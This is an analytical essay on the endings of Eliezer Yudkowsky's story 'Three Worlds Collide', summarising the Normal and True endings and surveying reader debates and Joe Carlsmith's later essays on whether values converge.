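Before anyone can reply, the Lady 3rd calls for an answer. Akon says he cannot speak for all humankind. She asks whether he is an exceptional human decision-maker. He says not particularly, and she concludes that most others would probably decide as he does. Akon thinks again about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Any species that travels by starline can destroy its own stars, so those that couldn't cooperate would have killed themselves long before meeting anyone. The two alien species had known about the danger and avoided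 it, while humanity survived by keeping the secret from itself. He believes the Superhappies have cooperated as fairly as they could, and he tells her he is inclined to accept.

She then asks whether humanity is allied with the Babyeaters. Akon says no without thinking, and the Superhappies immediately destroy the Babyeater ship. The Lady 3rd explains that her ship had promised the Babyeaters nothing, that the attack will make the coming invasion easier, and that the children would suffer from any delay. She expects the operation to take several weeks, which some readers thought was too short for anything except extermination. Akon promises not to warn the Babyeaters. As the Superhappies leave for home to prepare, he orders his own ship back to Huygens. The Pilot screams and lunges forward. Standing behind "his target", the Confessor draws the stunner that he may use only on someone whose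 mind has broken down, and the chapter ends while his arm is still moving.

### The readers' challenge

Yudkowsky offered two ways to complete the sentence. In the first, the Confessor anaesthetised the Lord Pilot. He left the second blank and said it would become the True Ending only if someone suggested it in the comments before he posted the first ending the next day. Otherwise the first would be the true one. He posted the first ending as Part 6 on 4 February 2009, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending*, a later discussion thread on LessWrong, so readers had from 3 to 4 February to suggest the second.

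Some readers feared that they would lose a chapter if they answered wrongly. Yudkowsky explained that they would get the same three remaining instalments whatever happened, and that the challenge decided only which ending had really taken place in the story's world. He had borrowed the idea from visual novels, illustrated interactive stories in which one storyline often has two endings. One is called the True Ending, and the other is called "Good" or "Normal" depending on which of the two is sadder. He had written his first ending before he realised that another was possible, and he wanted the choice to be harder than a vote.

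Readers weren't sure what counted as an answer. One thought that it was enough to name somebody else for the Confessor to stun. Another doubted that Yudkowsky's grand challenge would ask for less than four bits of information, meaning a choice among fewer than sixteen possibilities. Most commenters tried to work out a plan:

- The Confessor could stun everyone and blow up the nova system himself. Others asked at once about the Babyeater children.
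- The crew could wait a week for a Superhappy fleet to enter Babyeater space and then blow up the nova system behind it. Some who liked this had misread the chapter and thought that the Superhappies were going straight to the Babyeaters, when in fact they were going home first.
- Humans could rig stars to explode and use the threat to bargain for better terms. A variant was to exploit the Superhappies' sympathy by threatening to hurt themselves.
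- The crew could warn the Babyeaters and ask them to destroy the star, or follow the Superhappies home and destroy theirs.
- The Superhappies could switch human pain off by default and let individuals turn it back on. This would protect children who had never agreed to suffer.

A few readers refused to accept the situation because meeting two alien species on one day seemed too unlikely. They suspected a test, a hallucination or a single powerful being controlling both species. Another commenter thought planning might be useless because the Superhappies seemed able to predict the crew. He compared this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory in which someone has forecast your choice and acted on the forecast before you make it. The story partly answers this in Part 7, where the Pilot says that the crew arranged for the aliens to hear "a plausible lie". Akon had meant every word,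 so even if the Superhappies had modelled him correctly, they had misjudged what the people around him would do.

The answer was to go back one jump and destroy Huygens instead. This would cut the Superhappies off from Earth but leave the nova's other starlines intact, so they could still rescue the Babyeater children. An early commenter suggested going one star back towards Earth, provided that this was the only link. Another spelled out the assumptions: the crew had used the only starline between human space and the nova, nobody can travel faster than light without a starline, and Huygens was thinly populated, quick to evacuate or expendable. This reader was not sure that they would actually do it. A third, Peter, wrote that "the correct way to defect is to destroy Huygens". The second ending became the True Ending.

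After Part 7 appeared, a reader asked Yudkowsky why he had thought of blowing up Earth before he thought of Huygens. He replied that Huygens "just didn't happen to cross my mind", and that he saw it was the better option as soon as he considered it.

### The Normal Ending

Part 6 takes place on Earth on the day the Superhappies arrive to change humanity. Crowds fill the streets and look up at the sky. Akon watches from the balcony of a hotel, which is guarded because many people want to attack him.

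The streets are emptier than they were a few weeks earlier. A quarter of the ship's crew killed themselves when they learned the terms, and Akon thinks the proportion on Earth is probably higher, though what remains of the government won't publish a figure. Many parents have also killed their children. The government tried to prevent this but had little to threaten people with, since they were about to die anyway. Workers carry the bodies out in plain boxes in case the Superhappies are watching from above. A Superhappy ambassador's ship followed the crew home almost at once, and humans have kept the deaths secret from it because the aliens would have tried to prevent them and nobody was willing to bargain away the option of dying.

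Akon understands the fear but not the suicides. He thinks death is the larger change, because it turns every part of a person into nothing. He also expects the survivors to regret the children's deaths much more bitterly once they think more like Superhappies, "just as they would regret not eating the tiny bodies of the infants".

The aliens have already kept part of their bargain. Their first ship was a mass of tentacles that disgusted the humans, but the new ones are shimmering crystal that both humans and Babyeaters would find beautiful. They lower long tendrils to the crowd. Nobody runs, and the stronger people hold the weaker ones. Akon steps into a capsule at the end of one tendril. On the way up he pinches his arm hard to feel pain once more, and begins to cry. The last line is "And he lived happily ever after."

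### The True Ending

In Part 7, the Confessor uses the stunner on Akon and starts giving orders. The Master of Fandom protests that Akon had not seemed insane, and the Confessor agrees. He stunned Akon because Akon was an honest man who would have kept his word. By his own count, the Confessor has betrayed his calling three times, and he gives up the title of Confessor. The Master of Fandom agrees to obey him and calls him *kiritsugu*, the Lady 3rd's title, which makes him flinch.

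Back at Huygens, the ship broadcasts a new prediction-market contract on the claim that the starline to Earth will become impassable in three hours and forty-one minutes, and that everyone still in the system will die within the following half hour. The crew bets nearly everything it owns on this. Trading on a discovery before publishing it is illegal, but the crew adds emergency signatures that carry penalties as severe as total confiscation. The signatures spread the contract through the markets almost as fast as the signal can travel. In an attached note, the crew mentions aliens and tells anyone with a starship to fill it with children and go. Traders with families immediately head for the starports.

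The President of the Huygens Central Clearinghouse demands an explanation. The Pilot tries to hide the plan by telling her only true things. But she already knew that a single ship could destroy a star, though not how, and she realises that the crew means to kill fifteen billion people. She has started an evacuation, but it cannot save even a tenth of the planet's children in the time allowed. With eight hours, she could bring in ships from Earth and get everyone out. Her own Confessor tells her that any delay increases the risk to the whole species. The President asks whether she is supposed to "shut up and multiply", Yudkowsky's phrase for deciding by the numbers even when the result feels monstrous, and the Confessor says yes. She refuses, saying that nobody knows how close the aliens are and that nobody has ever tested the weapon, which might burn the planet without closing the starline.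 When she threatens to destroy the ship unless it waits nine hours, her Confessor stuns her and lets the crew continue.

Readers questioned these times. One thought eight hours was far too short to evacuate a planet and suggested eight days. Yudkowsky replied that if anyone could get from Huygens to the starline in about 3.6 hours, a ship could make the round trip in 7.2. So many ships pass through Earth's system that there would always be plenty near the other end. Waiting eight days would make it practically certain that the Superhappies arrived first. The Normal Ending supports the crew's hurry, because the ambassador's ship follows them home and soon sends out small "daughters" to observe the rest of the human network.

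Ships are still leaving for Earth when the starline begins to fail. The crew has a few seconds to add to its final report, and the Pilot shouts, "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

### The epilogue

In Part 8 the star has exploded, and the blast will reach the crew in nine minutes. Ships full of children are stranded where the starline used to be, because they waited a moment too long for one more passenger. The Lady Sensory turns off the display. The crew joke about which goods hold their value in a market with nine minutes left, and the Master of Fandom asks for a little dignity.

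The Confessor tells them that at seventeen he raped and murdered a girl, and that he enjoyed it. He wonders whether what he is doing now finally makes up for it. The Engineer replies that they have just killed fifteen billion people, and the Confessor says that this is the amusing part. He compares them to the man who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, who he says would have broken down long before killing seventy thousand people by hand. Pressing a button is easier, he says, especially for someone who is sure it is right. The Pilot asks if he means that they did wrong. He says no, only that being sure is enough, whether or not the belief is true.

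Huygens was the Engineer's home planet. He had worried so much about failing to destroy it that his grief begins only now, and he wishes the blast would hurry. The Lady Sensory tells him he needn't hurt, because the Confessor could stun him and he would never wake up. He refuses, saying that if hurting is such a crime, the Superhappies are right. She had said earlier that nothing they did now mattered, and he tells her these moments are as real as any others in their lives.

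The Master of Fandom wants to end on something more uplifting. The Confessor says that people of this age would see the young man he had been only as an abused victim. He could never quite believe those excuses, and it had always bothered him that others saved the world while he hid, then rescued him too. He feels better now. When the Master asks whether his life is finally complete, so that he can die without regrets, everyone laughs. The Confessor starts to tell him not to be ridiculous, but the blast arrives before he finishes the word.

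## The dispute over the endings, 2009 to 2026

The science fiction novelist Peter Watts recommended the story on his blog while it was still running. His *In Praise of Baby-Eating* (2009) describes it as a first-contact story that Swift might have written, "if Jonathan Swift had had a background in game theory". Watts admired the aliens' biology, noted that the most violent act so far was the captain banging his face on a table, and urged his readers to catch up "before the genocide starts". Yudkowsky later opened his introduction to *Three Worlds Collide* with the line about Swift, and wrote there that the story had proved "widely popular and widely criticized".

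Some of the criticism appeared under Watts's post. One reader pointed out that Murray Leinster had put game theory into a first-contact story in 1945. Another felt the story lost its best problem when the Superhappies arrived, because humans no longer had to decide whether to interfere with the Babyeaters.

On Overcoming Bias, one commenter objected to arguing through fiction at all. The commenter said that people's moral views are inconsistent, and that a good writer can shift them by choosing which dilemmas readers meet and in what order. The commenter presumed that Yudkowsky had chosen his dilemmas to lead readers to his own beliefs, and saw no reason to trust those beliefs over any other novelist's. If that was his aim, he failed with many readers, who sided with the Superhappies.

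People still link to the story. The links listed under *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* include the announcement of a reading group at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, for 30 September 2025, and comments on two newer posts, *Honorable AI* in December 2025 and *What I did in the hedonium shockwave* in May 2026. But the main arguments about the endings date from the first week of February 2009.

### Fifteen billion deaths against the loss of pain

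Many commenters on Part 7 would have accepted the Superhappies' terms. One said he would refuse the change if it were offered as a gift, but could not see preferring fifteen billion deaths to it. When someone asked how many humans lived outside Huygens, he answered that the number probably wouldn't matter to him. Harming two people seemed to him less than twice as bad as harming one, and the badness might approach a limit as the number grew. If the limit for changing people is lower than the badness of killing fifteen billion, sparing any number of people the change would not justify the killing.

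The same reasoning also puts a ceiling on deaths, though, so it helps his case only if the ceiling for killing is much higher than the other one. Another reader replied that there might be fifteen trillion humans, so the suicides over the terms could outnumber the dead at Huygens. The story never gives humanity's population. But if the suicide rate aboard the ship, one in four, held everywhere, the suicides would pass fifteen billion once there were more than 60 billion people, the population of four planets like Huygens.

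Commenters in *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending*, the 2013 discussion thread, thought a competent species would have avoided those suicides. One argued that people with no acceptable choice turn to desperate ones, and that forcing happiness on everyone at once was a novice's mistake for a utilitarian. Someone replied that the Superhappies had already shown they weren't perfect at predicting humans. The reply is fair, but it also weakens the case for letting the Superhappies rebuild human minds.

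Another argument for accepting the offer was that people cling to their present nature out of status quo bias, a preference for things as they are simply because they are that way. The reader who made it said that a person of 25 is already very different from the same person at five, and nobody mourns the child. One check for this bias is to reverse the offer. If humans had never known pain or embarrassment, hardly anyone would sacrifice fifteen billion lives to gain them.

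This is a strong point against the Pilot, but not a decisive one, because people can reasonably value what they already have. Parents wouldn't swap their child for a slightly cleverer one, and few people would call that a bias. One commenter noted that Yudkowsky wants to eliminate biases and keep values, and doubted that the ambiguity between the two would go away. Another, writing under the introduction to *Three Worlds Collide*, suggested that strong moral beliefs trigger a defensive reaction during a hard choice, which stops the examination that might change them. If so, readers on either side of the dispute could react this way.

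*Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, an essay on the fan wiki All the Tropes, takes the usual objection to the change to be that it amounts to "wireheading", a life of pure stimulated pleasure. The name comes from experiments in which animals had electrodes in their brains, and the essay repeats a story of rats that pressed a pedal for stimulation until they died. It acknowledges having no citation for the story, and adds that wanting and liking run on different brain circuits, so the rats may not have enjoyed the stimulation. People object to wireheading because they want friends, new creations and discoveries, but the Superhappies have all of these, and came to the nova out of curiosity. The essay concludes that preferring Socrates dissatisfied to a satisfied pig is easy, but preferring him to "Archimedes satisfied" is much harder.

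All the Tropes calls a preference for the Normal Ending one of the most common reactions to the story. It gives no count, and nobody seems to have polled readers. Its argument is effective against the Confessor's question about having sex all day, but weaker against the terms themselves. The Lady 3rd offered to acquire a taste for more complex pleasures, which implies that her people's current pleasures are simple. Humans would also do more than give up pain. They would come to want to eat their infants, and nobody would be giving them that desire for their own benefit. One commenter was untroubled by this because the infants would never have been conscious. Another said that the aliens were giving an order, however reasonable they sounded, and that humans had no way to check their intentions.

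Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that the Superhappies were as nice as aliens could be while remaining "irrevocably opposed to human values". They were so nice, he added, that some of his readers agreed with them, and he wondered how that would turn out in real life. One reader objected that they weren't nice at all, because they couldn't share human experience and were reacting to expressions of pain they didn't understand. Another answered that wanting to rescue helpless victims from suffering is hardly the opposite of nice. Both replies can be right, because a rescuer can mean well and still misjudge what the victim needs.

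Some readers worried about what would happen after the first merger if the Superhappies kept meeting new species and compromising with each. Suppose, for illustration, that the first compromise gives human values a third of the weight. After ten more meetings, the human share falls to about one part in three thousand if each newcomer gets half the weight, or to a thirteenth if all species count equally. Another reader saw the prospect of more aliens as a reason to get the Superhappies' technology at once, in case the next species was less friendly.

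### Was the bargain fair?

Akon believed that the Superhappies would have proposed the same terms from a position of weakness. Many readers disagreed. Their best evidence was that the Babyeaters refused the Superhappies' terms and the Superhappies then destroyed their ship. One reader asked how an offer could be fair when only the side that wrote it accepted it. He thought the Superhappies should have offered more in return until they found terms the Babyeaters would accept, even if the Superhappies themselves couldn't, because the two sides could then have bargained between the two offers. Another asked how people would judge advanced Babyeaters who made a one-sided offer to weaker Superhappies and attacked when the Superhappies refused.

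The small example below, which uses invented numbers, shows what can go wrong. In bargaining theory, each side's disagreement point is what it gets without a deal, and neither side has reason to accept anything worse. Each species scores each outcome from 0 to 10 by its own values, and the human scores are roughly Akon's. In the "smaller deal", humans give up only the worst pain, and in return for technology the Babyeaters numb the children they eat.

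| Outcome | Babyeaters | Humans | Superhappies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each species goes its own way | 6 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| The Lady 3rd's terms | 2 | 7 | 9 | 18 |
| A smaller deal | 7 | 7 | 3 | 17 |
| Refusal, followed by force | 1 | 4 | 8 | 13 |

If "no deal" means that each species goes its own way, the Lady 3rd's terms leave the Babyeaters with 2 instead of 6. The terms look like a compromise because they have the highest total and every species changes something, but only the smaller deal gives every species more than the 6, 6 and 2 they would get with no deal.

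The total also means less than it seems to, because the three species' scores have no established common scale. Multiplying the Babyeaters' scores by ten makes going separate ways beat the Lady 3rd's terms by 68 to 36. Replacing Akon's 7 with the Pilot's score, perhaps 1, lowers the terms' total to 12, below the 14 for going separate ways.

If the Superhappies will impose their changes by force on anyone who refuses, the disagreement point becomes 1, 4 and 8. The terms are then an improvement for all three species, and the Superhappies have no reason to accept the smaller deal, which would cost them five points. So terms that are unfair compared with peace can still be acceptable when the alternative is war. When some readers complained that Akon should have said no, another replied that refusing would have meant death and the changes would have followed anyway. This explains why Akon agreed,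 but it doesn't make the offer fair.

Some readers also objected to what the Superhappies offered in return. A commenter under *In Praise of Baby-Eating* summed up the deal as forced child-eating in exchange for art and jokes. On Overcoming Bias, another pointed out that humans had never asked the Superhappies to change. The Lady 3rd assumed that humans would value a new sense of humour in her species as much as her species valued an end to human pain. If she was wrong, humans could have released her from that half of the deal and asked to keep more of themselves, with little loss to either side, but Akon never tried this.

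Other readers wanted him to use the supernova as a threat. One suggested automatic detonators, so that the Superhappies would know the humans weren't bluffing. Another argued that both species would do better by negotiating over the weapon than by losing Huygens, and that the Superhappies should therefore have committed in advance not to destroy a ship that raised the subject. The crew had no such assurance, and the aliens thought at least fifteen times as fast, so keeping quiet was prudent.

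A familiar answer to threats is never to give in, since nobody gains by threatening someone who will predictably refuse. This policy would serve the Superhappies well against humans who threatened to hurt themselves, but it is less useful to the humans. A blackmailer would rather not carry out the threat, while the Superhappies want to end human pain for its own sake and would still want to if humans were certain to refuse.

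Readers also argued about whether the crew had defected in a Prisoner's Dilemma. One pointed out that in a real dilemma both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, whereas the crew preferred closing the starline to accepting the Superhappies' terms. It would have been a dilemma only if the Superhappies had been offering to share technology or change themselves while leaving humans alone, and he thought they never had been. Another held that against an opponent who can predict you, the right choice is the one with the best outcome, counting how your way of deciding affects what the opponent does. By that standard, he thought, deceiving the Superhappies through a sincere Akon and then destroying Huygens was the closest available option to cooperation. That seems too generous to the crew. The ship got away because the Superhappies trusted Akon's word, and a species known to stun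 its honest negotiators could not expect the same trust again.

### Would the Superhappies find another way in?

If the Superhappies would find humans again anyway, the deaths of fifteen billion people only delayed that. Yudkowsky's answer relies on the layout of the starlines, which is unrelated to distances in ordinary space. He considered it exceedingly unlikely that humans would ever find the Babyeaters again once Huygens was gone, and the same should hold for Superhappies looking for humans.

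One reader replied that exponential growth overcomes any reasonable improbability. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a new starline has one chance in a trillion of reaching a system next to human space. The Superhappies would have to open about a trillion of them, or forty doublings from one. That would take 58 days at one doubling every 35 hours, the rate at which their ship grew at the nova, or 800 years at one every twenty years.

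A larger universe helps only a little, since making it a thousand times larger adds only ten doublings. Even at odds of one in 10 to the hundredth power, about 332 doublings would be enough, which would take some 6,600 years at the slower rate. Yudkowsky's better defence is therefore that it wasn't clear the Superhappies were expanding quickly. The ship at the nova was feeding on debris and energy that most places lack. But nothing in the story guarantees that they will expand slowly, and they have just learned of a whole species in pain.

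A commenter proposed the harsher remedy of destroying Earth's star instead. Most colonies connect through Earth, so this would break humanity into many pieces, and some could survive indefinitely if pieces split faster than aliens found them. Another reader replied that aliens would eventually reach each piece too, unless the splitting never stopped.

A simple model supports both of them. In it, each piece splits in two at an average rate *f*, and aliens find each piece at an average rate *c*. If *f* is no greater than *c*, the aliens eventually find every piece. If *f* is greater, a single piece has a chance of 1 − *c*/*f* of leaving descendants that nobody ever finds. That chance is one half if splits are twice as frequent as discoveries. Starting from ten pieces raises it to 1 − (1/2)^10, or about 99.9 per cent. Humanity would lose Earth, then another star for every split, for as long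 as it lasts.

The True Ending also leaves humanity knowing about the supernova weapon, a danger that got little attention. One reader asked how humanity would survive the next few months now that everyone knew about it, and another thought it was just a bigger atomic bomb. The Pilot encrypted the method so that only one scientist could read it. But the crew had announced the closing of the starline hours in advance, and any physicist who wondered how they knew could start testing with an ordinary ship's drive.

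### Do people's values converge on reflection?

Some readers were most interested in the disagreement itself. One remarked that a fairly homogeneous group had reacted to the endings in totally different ways, and concluded that real aliens might be far stranger than Yudkowsky's. Another appreciated the Superhappies' values more than those of some other commenters.

Readers disagreed partly about facts. One accepted the terms on condition that losing pain wouldn't damage the rest of the human mind. Another, undecided, said small changes to the story could sway him either way. Better information might bring such readers together, but it would be less likely to reconcile the commenter who put a ceiling on badness with one who held that human individuality was worth practically any number of lives.

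It is also unclear which reactions count as evidence of people's values. A reader who would have abandoned the Babyeater children pointed out that he bought ice cream instead of saving starving children, and suggested that most people were like him. Someone objected that people often fail to act on what they value. A third replied that only people who think they ought to skip the ice cream can use this excuse.

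A commenter on *In Praise of Baby-Eating* proposed that the better moral view in such disputes is the one an impartial observer would take after experiencing every life involved, including those of the children being eaten. By this test he judged the Babyeaters simply wrong and thought the Superhappies were overreacting to mild human suffering. Someone replying questioned the word "mild", since two bowls of rice a day would be a windfall to some people and a hardship to Bill Gates. The first commenter answered that he meant the suffering as the sufferer feels it, not the onlooker's revulsion. The Babyeaters are a problem for his proposal because they already love their children and feel for them, and eat them anyway.

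The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to these questions in a series of essays in January 2024. One of them, *Deep atheism and AI risk*, uses the Babyeaters to illustrate "deep atheism", a mistrust that extends beyond God to nature and to intelligence itself. The suffering of children is an old argument against a benevolent creator. The example of the Babyeaters adds that a species can become clever, reflect on its morality and still go on eating its children. Carlsmith also checked the beetle experiment that Yudkowsky had cited as a real case of group selection producing cannibals, and did not see that result in the paper, which removes one piece of support for the Babyeaters' biology.

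*An even deeper atheism*, published a week later, extends the mistrust to other people. Yudkowsky had argued in *Value is Fragile* that a future shaped by slightly wrong values could be worthless. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the reasoning, two sets of values that agree in everyday cases can favor very different outcomes when a very powerful agent pursues each to its limit, because the search then reaches outcomes far from any case on which they agreed. This argument applies to humans as well as to aliens and machines. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most things today, but at the limit the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky counts as a ruined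 future.

Carlsmith calls the idea that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He doesn't claim it is false, and he expects a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer would. The comments from 2009 can't decide the question, since they record what people thought within days of reading a story. They do show that sharing a culture and a taste for Yudkowsky's essays is not enough to produce agreement.

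Carlsmith applies this to artificial intelligence. People already live among others whose values they wouldn't trust with absolute power, and they manage partly because nobody has it. The danger from AI then looks more like a problem of the balance of power than of values. He warns against taking much comfort from this, because humans too weak to bargain might be left out of whatever arrangement the machines made with one another. Akon's crew is in much the same position, except that the Superhappies care what happens to them.

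In *Being nicer than Clippy*, named after the paperclip maximizer, Carlsmith argues that decent people give some weight to what others want and also respect boundaries. He imagines law-abiding neighbours who spend all their money on paperclips, and thinks a liberal society should leave them alone. He would extend similar tolerance to peaceful AIs with odd goals, though not to anyone who tortures in private. He points out that Yudkowsky made his aliens eat conscious, suffering children, when he could have written a species that merely wasted its resources. Intervening against the Babyeaters therefore protects the children's boundaries. By these standards, the Superhappies do well at giving weight to what others want, since they offer to adopt other species' values, but badly at respecting boundaries.

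Yudkowsky later put a human in the Superhappies' place. Carlsmith describes an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer belonging to very slow aliens who practise something like factory farming. Fridman could think far faster and might remake their world. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Fridman was nice and wouldn't slaughter them all on his way out, but pressed him to want their world changed. Carlsmith accepts that preventing such suffering can justify crossing a boundary, but thinks Fridman should mostly leave the aliens alone if all they do is make paperclips. A human child with a broken finger, whose parents believe that some pain is worth having, falls somewhere between those two cases.
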